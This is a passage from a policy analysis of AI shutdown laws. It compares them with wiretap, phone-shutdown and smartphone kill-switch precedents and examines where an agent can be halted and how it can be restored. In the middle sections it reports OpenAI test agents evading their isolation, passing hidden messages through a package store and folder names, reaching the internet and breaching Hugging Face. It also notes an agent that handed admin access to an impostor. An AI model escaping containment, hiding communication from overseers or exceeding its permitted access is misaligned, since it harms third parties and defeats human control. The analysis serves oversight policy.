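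Congress also kept the capability separate from the legal power to use it. According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), CALEA did not change the scope of the government's wiretapping powers, which come from older statutes. Police still need a court order or other lawful authorisation. The committee's bill also required a carrier's employee to activate any interception on its switching premises, so that police could not start one remotely. People who propose requiring an AI shutdown capability but restricting who may order its use want a similar arrangement.

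The House Judiciary Committee added a financial restraint. The government would pay to adapt existing equipment, with at least $500 million authorised, and would permanently pay for any extra capacity that police needed. An agency that wanted to run more taps at once would therefore have to fund them. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent restraint. Freeh (1995), then the FBI's director, wrote that the law "neither expands authority nor ability" and only preserved what police could already do.

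### The extension to internet services

The committee expressly excluded internet service providers. It called earlier proposals to cover every provider of electronic communications impractical and unjustified. It intended the Act's requirements to be "both a floor and a ceiling" and expected the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to interpret them narrowly. But Congress let the FCC treat the provider of another service as a telephone company if the service replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and covering it was in the public interest.

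The FCC did not use this provision for ten years. In March 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to declare that CALEA covered broadband and internet phone calls. The FCC largely agreed in its *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) and gave the newly covered companies 18 months to comply.

The decision depended on what "substantial portion" meant. In 1994, the House Judiciary Committee had described a service that replaces local telephone service for "a substantial portion of the public within a state". The FCC instead asked whether a service replaced a significant part of an individual subscriber's previous use of a phone line, no matter how few people had switched. Broadband met this test because it replaced the dial-up connection.

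The D.C. Circuit upheld the order 2–1 in June 2006, calling it a "reasonable policy choice". In dissent, Judge Harry Edwards called it an "unauthorized attempt to legislate new and better tools for law enforcement". Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, objected that Congress had meant the law for the phone network of its day, not the internet twelve years later, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*.

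The FCC nevertheless had a good argument. In 1994 people commonly reached the internet through a phone line, which the Act covered, and the committee expected police to intercept internet traffic there. When customers moved to broadband, the Act would no longer have covered their connection to the internet. Police could already tap internet communications with a court order, so the FCC made more companies prepare for taps without expanding whom police could listen to. The duty to build wiretap capability spread to an industry that Congress had chosen to leave out, but its purpose stayed the same.

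The yearly revisions in H.R. 9917 could extend the mandate beyond its original purpose, because they would give the Department of Homeland Security more discretion than CALEA gave the FCC. The department would not have to show that a newly covered system had replaced an old one.

### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American telecommunications companies. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, reached around 80 providers in the United States and abroad, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). It obtained communications of about 150 high-value targets, including people connected with then President-elect Donald Trump. The FBI and CISA confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

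People disagree about how far the wiretap law was to blame. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, attributes the hack's success to the system that CALEA required companies to create. A senior FBI official told Nextgov and other outlets that the hackers did get into the wiretap systems, but had not necessarily entered every company through them. At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network first. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) noted that the government had not publicly disclosed the hackers' methods.

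The FBI's account is more specific, and it still counts against the mandate. Even if the hackers came in through a badly protected router, the wiretap system gave them something valuable to steal. A foreign government that knows whom the FBI is watching can warn its spies. The rule that an employee must activate a tap was a check on the police, and it probably did little to protect the system from intruders already in the carrier's network.

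Information about surveillance is also at risk after the government receives it. On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity in one of its own systems, which stores data on calls to and from surveillance targets. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reported that the intruders had probably seen targets' phone numbers. The FBI classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Under H.R. 9917, Homeland Security would similarly hold non-public information from AI companies and might keep lists of users it wanted suspended. Congress would have to protect the department's records as well as the companies' controls.

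A shutdown control is less useful to a spy than a wiretap, however. A spy wants to listen unnoticed for months, and stopping a popular model would attract attention within minutes. Saboteurs and extortionists would be more interested. Salt Typhoon shows that capable attackers will look for legally required controls, but it is weaker evidence about how often they would use one to cause an outage.

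### SOP 303 and the BART shutdown

Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) is a federal protocol for shutting down mobile networks in an emergency, mainly to stop anyone using a phone to set off a bomb. It grew out of the kind of improvisation that supporters of AI shutdown laws want to avoid. After the 2005 London bombings, Homeland Security temporarily cut mobile service in New York because it feared a coordinated attack, according to Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*. The department had no procedure for doing so, and SOP 303 followed.

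SOP 303 allows shutdowns ranging from a single tunnel or bridge to a metropolitan area. State homeland security advisers are among the officials who can make the decision. Court documents quoted in The New American's *DHS Ordered to Explain Secret Plan to Shut Down Phone Service* describe a "voluntary process" for shutting down and restoring service. SOP 303 is therefore an agreement on how to use equipment that phone companies already had, and it doesn't require them to build anything. Unlike SB 1047 and H.R. 9917, it plans for restoring service.

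In July 2011, a police officer working for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a San Francisco transit agency, shot and killed a homeless man. During one of the protests that followed, in August, BART cut off mobile service in several stations for three hours, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*. EPIC's *DC Circuit Backs Agency Secrecy on "Internet Kill Switch"* (2015) describes the protest as peaceful. Passengers who weren't involved in the protest also lost service, including anyone who needed to call for help.

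The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that BART "supposedly" used SOP 303, but nobody has confirmed this. If it did, a protocol meant for bomb threats was being used against protesters within six years. If BART acted on its own, the episode still shows that a local agency will cut off phone service for a reason far short of a bomb threat, but not that having a protocol made BART more likely to do so.

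EPIC asked Homeland Security for the protocol and sued when the department refused to release it. A district court ruled for EPIC, but in 2015 an appeals court held that the law exempted "much if not all" of the text from disclosure, according to Justia's summary of *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015). The exemption covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life. In January 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and by then EPIC had obtained a redacted copy (EPIC, 2016).

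The department had a reason for secrecy, since a bomber who knew the procedure might find a way around it. But if the criteria are secret, nobody outside the government can judge whether a shutdown met them. The New American, a partisan magazine, reported that there was no documented case of the department invoking SOP 303, which is only mildly reassuring because the protocol is secret. A legislature can avoid part of this problem by publishing the conditions for a shutdown and keeping only the technical steps confidential. H.R. 9917 at least states its triggers publicly.

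### California's court-order rule

A year after the BART shutdown, the California Legislature passed *SB 1160* (2012), a bill requiring a judge's order before a government body interrupted communications to protect public safety or prevent a crime. The bill also applied to a provider "acting at the request of a governmental entity", which would have stopped officials from avoiding the judge by asking a company to cut service voluntarily. A federal AI law could use similar wording, since officials got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 by asking.

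California later added a court-order requirement to its Public Utilities Code. Under the California Code, an agency that did not have time to apply for an order within six hours had to give the court a signed statement of intent. The California Law Revision Commission's *Government Interruption of Communication Service* (2015) proposed extending the requirement to every type of communication service. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) repealed the old section and added a new version to the Penal Code.

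The California Code (2023) now lets an agency interrupt service without first getting a court order if there is an extreme emergency with immediate danger of death or great bodily injury, too little time to get an order, and grounds that would have justified one. *Section 11475* of the California Penal Code (2023) requires the agency to then apply to a court within six hours if possible, and within 24 hours at most. The definitions in *Penal Code section 11470* include transit districts, so the rule covers agencies like BART. They also count cutting off a single customer as an interruption, so even narrow measures are subject to review.

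California thus allows fast action but makes officials apply to a judge within a day, which H.R. 9917 would never require of Homeland Security.

The rule also shows that the spread of a control can be reversed. After one misuse, California's legislators made further misuse harder. However, they could bind only state and local bodies, so a federal official would not need a Californian judge's permission to use SOP 303.

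### Government internet shutdowns

Some governments routinely cut off the internet. The #KeepItOn coalition, led by the digital rights group Access Now, campaigns against these shutdowns and counts them. Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, with at least one in effect every day of the year. The previous record was 304, in 2024, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026). Conflict was the most common trigger for the third year in a row.

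Officials also use the same measure for different reasons. Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) links widespread internet disruptions in Russia both to alleged drone threats and to major political events. Critics of AI shutdown powers fear this pattern, in which a government cites security to justify a measure and then uses it to control politics. Access Now is a campaigning group, and some of the threats it treats as pretexts may have been real, but a political event is not in itself an emergency.

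The trend is less certain than the total. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that the coalition began in 2016 with about 70 organisations and now has more than 366. More observers will find more shutdowns, so part of any long-term rise may reflect better monitoring. Deliberate shutdowns are also increasingly hard to distinguish from other disruptions, according to the Internet Society (2026). These difficulties could easily account for an increase of nine cases in a year, or about 3 percent.

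The number of shutdowns also gives a different picture from their duration. The Internet Society found that China had spent the most days under a shutdown because of one exceptionally long case. India's shutdowns are almost all regional, often limited to particular districts. A district-wide shutdown is narrower than a national one, but officials may order it more readily, as in the earlier calculation about cheaper halts.

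Governments with central control over their country's networks probably shut them down more often. An annual count of shutdowns cannot establish that this control is the cause, because these governments may also face weaker courts and have more reason to silence their opponents. A proper test would compare similar governments with and without close control over internet providers during similar elections or protests. Even a clear result would apply only loosely to a requirement that AI developers build a shutdown capability, since a government can order internet providers to cut service whether or not a law has made them prepare for it.

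### California's smartphone kill switch

The best counterexample also comes from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) required smartphones made from 1 July 2015 and sold in the state to include a way to disable them after a theft. During setup, the phone asks the owner to turn the feature on. A thief cannot remove the lock by resetting the phone, but an owner who recovers the phone can make it work again. A draft of the bill explicitly required the lock to be "reversible".

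The law gives control to the person who would suffer from a mistake. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section § 22760* allows only the authorised user, or somebody the user has chosen, to switch the lock feature off. Legislators addressed government use at the outset by requiring any agency that wants to use the lock to interrupt service to follow the court-order rule California adopted after the BART shutdown. The California Code (2017) also protects emergency calls by not requiring any lock that would interfere with the 911 system.

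The evidence that the law reduced thefts is weak. San Francisco's district attorney reported that smartphone thefts made up 60 percent of the city's robberies (Djuhana, 2015, *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect*), but that figure is from before the law took effect, so it shows only the size of the problem. A later fall in thefts would also be hard to attribute to the law, because phone prices and policing change, and manufacturers probably sold the same phones in other states, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

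The locks have caused no public controversy like the one over BART, but a few cases of misuse could go unnoticed, because a victim might see only a phone that had stopped working. Officials also have little reason to misuse the locks. Police can ask the phone company to cut off a suspect's service, and they need the phone to work if they want to read the suspect's messages. The law's good record may owe as much to this lack of motive as to its safeguards.

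### How far the comparison holds

| Control | Did a law make companies build it? | Who decides to use it? | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | Yes | Usually a judge, at the government's request | More companies had to build it, and hackers reached it |
| SOP 303 | No, companies agreed to it | Officials, under mostly secret criteria | Perhaps, if BART used it |
| Internet shutdowns | It varies by country | Usually the government | Governments use them in conflicts and for political control |
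| Smartphone lock | Yes | The phone's owner | Not as far as anybody has shown |

The clearest cases of officials using a control for doubtful purposes are the BART shutdown and the internet shutdowns, where officials could act without first getting a judge's approval. CALEA spread differently, through an agency that had the power to extend the law to new companies and did so at the request of the police. The smartphone lock, which its owner controls, seems to have stayed within its purpose.

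H.R. 9917 resembles the controls that spread. An official could order a shutdown before any court had considered it, and the official's department could require more companies to prepare for one. SB 1047 is closer to the smartphone law because the developer would have kept control of the switch. The resemblance is imperfect because a shutdown would also have cut off the developer's customers, who could not have restored service themselves.

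These controls also differ from an AI shutdown because most of them affect people's ability to speak to each other, and a government that fears protests has an obvious reason to interfere with that. Stopping a company's model does not usually silence anybody, and customers can often switch to another model. Governments would therefore probably be less tempted to misuse a shutdown power, although the temptation would grow if people came to depend on AI for news or political organising. Officials may also want to punish a company, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests, and a shutdown order would suit that purpose better than a wiretap.

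Misuse of a shutdown control should also be easier to notice than misuse of a wiretap. CALEA requires carriers to make taps unobtrusive, while users notice when a widely used model goes offline. But this protection is weakest for the narrow measures that supporters prefer. If a company suspends a single account at the government's request, the user may assume that the company acted alone. A law that requires narrow controls therefore needs to give users a way to learn when an official was involved.

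Only two of the four controls in the table, CALEA and the smartphone lock, clearly began with a law that made companies build something. One spread and the other apparently did not, which is consistent with almost any underlying rate. If half of all such laws led to wider use, the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen laws spread would be 50 percent. If the rate were one in ten or nine in ten, the chance would still be 18 percent.

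The examples are also not a random selection, because people remember wiretap systems that hackers accessed and phone networks that officials cut off during protests, and forget controls that nobody misused. None of the cases shows what officials would have done without the control. Police were tapping phones long before CALEA, and Homeland Security cut service in New York before SOP 303 existed.

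How a control spread is more informative than the number of cases. The FCC's decision shows that an agency can extend a duty to build a control to companies the legislature meant to exclude, and that a court can find this lawful. That strengthens the case for putting a minimum company size in any AI statute. The BART shutdown is weaker support for the claim that preparing a control tempts officials to use it, because no law had required the agency to prepare.

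## What a halt can reach and what can be restored

An AI agent usually can't be shut down at a single point, because its parts run on several companies' machines and some of its work may already be under way in other people's systems. How narrowly a halt can be targeted therefore depends on which part someone is able to stop. Whether the halt can be reversed depends on what the developer saved and on how other people were affected while the model was off.

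### Six places to stop an agent

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to reorder stock. The agent's program runs on a server that the retailer rents from a cloud company, and it calls a model that runs on the developer's servers. When the model returns an order, the program places it with a supplier. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent like this.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can continue after a stop | SB 1047 | H.R. 9917 |
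|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The developer | Instructions the model has already sent | Covered | Covered |
| The program's connections to tools and services | The business using the agent | The program, which may find another route | Only in the developer's own products | Perhaps, in the covered company's own products |
| The program's server | That business or its cloud company | The program, if somebody starts it elsewhere | Only in the developer's own products | Perhaps, in the covered company's own products |
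| The model's servers | The developer | The program, with requests already sent | Covered, with a separate duty on large computing clusters | Covered through the company that runs the model |
| The chips | The chipmaker or a regulator | Chips that customers already have | Not covered, though a cluster operator could switch off its machines | Not covered |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Anything the agent has started elsewhere | Not covered | Not covered |

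If the developer stops the model, the supplier still ships whatever the agent has ordered. If the retailer cuts the connection to that supplier, the agent may try another. Cutting the power also stops everything else that shares it and may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

The retailer's own controls are the narrowest, because they stop only this agent and don't affect the developer's other customers. But neither American text would require the retailer to have them. The developer could achieve nearly the same result by suspending the retailer's account, which H.R. 9917 would require it to be able to do, although the retailer might then lose other services that use the same account. The retailer may also have written its program to switch to another company's model when the first stops responding. That is sensible protection against an outage, but it would also keep a faulty agent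 running after the developer had halted its model.

Perez reads H.R. 9917 as covering none of the servers, chips or power supply. That reading is slightly too narrow, because a company that stops inference must do so on whatever servers run the model. The bill's definition of a covered system may also include agent software that the company runs itself. The gap is that a firm that only rents out machines would have no duty to prepare, whereas SB 1047 included one for operators of large clusters.

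For chips, the obstacle is technical as well as legal. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of various controls and found no technological hurdles to restricting computing at the level of a data centre. They gave controls built into the chips their lowest rating, meant for technology without a working prototype. A government that wanted to halt a model through its hardware would therefore probably have had to switch off whole machines, including any doing unrelated work.

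Neither American text would make these companies act together to stop an agent. Perez compares the problem to the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to cooperate to contain it, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A law could require the companies behind an agent to agree on a joint plan beforehand, as Perez recommends.

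Each extra control also needs a reliable way to check who is using it. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. A capable system may also resist being stopped, so the controls should work without its cooperation.

### The Hugging Face breach

Choosing among these places requires knowing which agent to stop and who runs it. When OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and OpenAI was unaware of the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

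The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI had still meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they got around these restrictions through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI had given them access to. According to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which Perez cites, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages there and 700 joined the attack.

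OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory, and the next day OpenAI discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used, then resumed its hacking tests with the same models on 7 July. By the following day, agents were passing messages again, this time in folder names, and had found another way onto the internet.

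Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access in several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When the company announced the breach on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the attack.

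The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the agents to the breach only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. An alarm about other activity had led OpenAI to examine files the agents had stored outside the company, and some of the credentials in those files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face.

Better monitoring or an easy way for companies to compare evidence might have shortened that week, but a better off-switch at OpenAI would not have. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, and the two companies worked out what had happened within a day of comparing their findings.

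Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems, which are not among Perez's six places. Any target can try this without knowing who is responsible, but it protects only that target. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access there. Halting the first model would not have removed those keys or the script that the earlier agents had installed on Hugging Face's machines to check for new commands every five seconds.

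OpenAI also took nine days to find and shut down every running copy of its own model, although it controlled all of them. It stopped the tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. Two days later it stopped all training and inference for the main research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, a checkpoint that received little traffic. It may have been less hurried after cutting the tests' network access on the first day. Still, SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to stop "all" copies promptly, which requires an up-to-date list of what is running and where.

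### How often somebody stops a harmful system

The breach is a single, unusual case. Perez's study of past incidents is broader, but its categories need careful reading before anyone uses them to argue for requiring a shutdown capability.

Perez started with 1,480 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses going back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the method, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the remaining 1,400. Excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

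Of the 241 incidents where something stopped the system, 76 ended by a company's own decision. Government agencies stopped the system in 58, courts in 41, and cloud companies or platforms in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

Perez found no stop in 80 percent of the incidents, but that figure partly reflects the study's definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. Many AI accidents are over in a second. In 2016 a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. The study does not count this as a stop, but it does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018. The difference may be defensible, but it shows how much the count depends on judgement.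 The database is also biased towards failures, because a system that somebody quietly switched off in time is less likely to appear in it.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test continue resembles the 340 cases in which somebody could have stopped the system and did not. Perez gives a simpler example from outside AI, in which an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, trapped a man by his clothing in February 2026. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind passengers about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped somebody else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents prove very little, but they suggest that a shutdown law should require practice as well as equipment.

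In cases where a stop was possible but absent, the split between missing legal authority (506 cases) and missing technology (126) depends heavily on the rule that counts deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Perez adopted this rule on the grounds that victims mainly lack someone with a duty to remove the content. Claude cited it in 331 of the 506 cases. Counting all 331 as technical gaps instead would leave 175 legal gaps and 457 technical ones. That assumption is extreme, but Perez acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, so a reader could reasonably reclassify many of the cases.

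The figures for agents have a different problem, because vehicles and robots account for 23 of the 30 cases in which technology was missing. In one typical case, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the bright sky. The car lacked the ability to recognise the danger, so neither an off-switch at Tesla's headquarters nor any of the capabilities in H.R. 9917 would have helped.

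The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80 percent of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also reviewed 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The finding that most incidents had no stop is fairly robust, because about 83 percent of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically had none. The division between legal and technical gaps is much less robust, because the study has no measure of how often the models agreed on it.

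### Restarting a training run

Stopping a training run is easy to reverse, at least technically. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and usually what else the training software needs to continue, such as its place in the data and its record of recent adjustments. To resume, engineers load the checkpoint onto the chips and repeat any training done since it was saved.

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $200,000 an hour, and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A sudden halt would destroy 15 minutes of work on average, worth $50,000, and at most 30 minutes, worth $100,000. With a few minutes' warning, the developer could save a new checkpoint and lose almost nothing. But if the chips then sat idle for a week, the rent would be $33.6 million, 672 times the value of the work lost in an average sudden halt. The developer could reduce this cost by using the chips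 for something else, if the order allowed it.

The length of a halt therefore matters far more than its suddenness. A legislature that wanted to limit the losses from stopping training could safely let officials order a halt quickly, provided it also made the order expire soon and set clear terms for restarting.

Developers already restart training often. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and most of those were due to faulty hardware. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every half hour, so a developer at that scale has to automate most of its recovery.

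These interruptions were short, however. After a six-month halt, the developer may have lost staff and given up its rented chips, and a competitor may have released a better model. The checkpoint would still work, but finishing the model might no longer be worthwhile.

Restoring the latest checkpoint can also restore the problem. OpenAI's research model was in training during the weeks when earlier agents were passing messages through Artifactory, and it may have learned some of its behaviour then. A developer that finds a fault entered its model two weeks ago has to go back to a checkpoint from before then, if it kept one. In the example, repeating two weeks of training would cost $67.2 million. If a company were under an order, H.R. 9917 would require it to preserve the model's weights, which are enough to run the model, but the bill doesn't mention older checkpoints or the other information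 that makes it easy to resume training.

### Restarting a model that people use

A finished model is simpler to restore, because the developer only has to load the weights onto servers and reopen access. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 the day after the government lifted its controls. But the developer needs to guard the weights during the halt, since anyone who stole them could still run the model. OpenAI (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, it encrypted its research model, moved the related checkpoints to restricted storage, and removed the copies from their original locations. OpenAI could still study or restart the model, but its researchers could not run it casually.

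A developer could struggle to restart its servers after an emergency halt if its shutdown controls depend on the systems they shut down. OpenAI had a similar problem on 11 December 2024, when a newly installed monitoring service overloaded the system that manages its servers. Engineers could not promptly remove the service because their tools relied on the same system, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed for more than four hours.

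Customers may take longer than the developer to recover from a shutdown. On 19 July 2024, for example, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next five days. Halting an AI model would not normally disable its customers' computers, so most customers would recover sooner. But an airline that used a model to assign its crews could also face days of disruption after a short outage, because its planes and staff would be in the wrong places.

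Falling back to an earlier version of the model could prevent much of this. The older version is already trained, and customers' software can often use it with few changes. But it must be free of the fault that prompted the halt, and the developer must keep enough servers available to run it. Customers also need to test it beforehand, because instructions written for one version may give worse results with another. H.R. 9917 would only make the Department of Homeland Security consider requiring such a fallback. The EU AI Act says only that high-risk systems "may" achieve robustness through backup plans.

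A fallback from the same developer is no help if the developer's whole service is down or if its rules block what the customer needs. Hugging Face had the second problem when it tried to use leading commercial models to analyse an attack on it. The models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's questions from an attacker's. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that it said would usually take days. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

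Hospitals, banks and utilities have more at stake, and Perez argues that the law should require them to maintain a minimum service without AI. A hospital would have to be able to triage patients and a bank to authorise payments, even if more slowly. Existing American rules for these sectors require emergency and recovery plans, but Perez found none that requires an institution to be able to provide its service without AI. Such a duty would probably do more to make shutdowns tolerable than anything in SB 1047 or H.R. 9917, because both bills would have the developer or the government consider critical infrastructure, while only an institution such as a hospital knows how it would operate without the model.

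### What no restart can undo

Some of the harm a system caused before it was halted remains, however well the developer preserves the model. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and copied some private data into public repositories. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not take back the private data from anyone who had already seen it. A bank may be able to recover a payment that an agent sent to the wrong account, but only if the recipient still has the money.

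A halt can also cause harm by interrupting a task halfway. Suppose an airline's agent is moving 300 passengers to new flights, and it has cancelled their old tickets but not yet bought new ones when the model stops. The passengers would have been better off if the agent had finished or never started. Banks and databases avoid this problem by grouping related steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Perez notes that many agents lack this protection.

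Chemical plants face a more dangerous version of the same problem, because a sudden loss of power can trigger the gas release that a shutdown is meant to prevent. Operators therefore write down the shutdown steps in advance and train people to follow them in order. An agent with access to important systems could similarly stop accepting new tasks, finish or reverse those in progress, and then shut down. In an emergency there may not be time for this, so the developer also needs a way to skip the procedure and a record of unfinished tasks that people can work through afterwards.

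Perez suggests preparing for late or failed halts by delaying the actions that would be hardest to reverse. A bank could hold an agent's large transfers for an hour, and a storage company could keep deleted files recoverable for a month. Anyone who stopped the agent within that time could also cancel the transfers or restore the files. The delay would inconvenience every customer whose agent was working properly, and it could be dangerous in a hospital, so Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies waiting.
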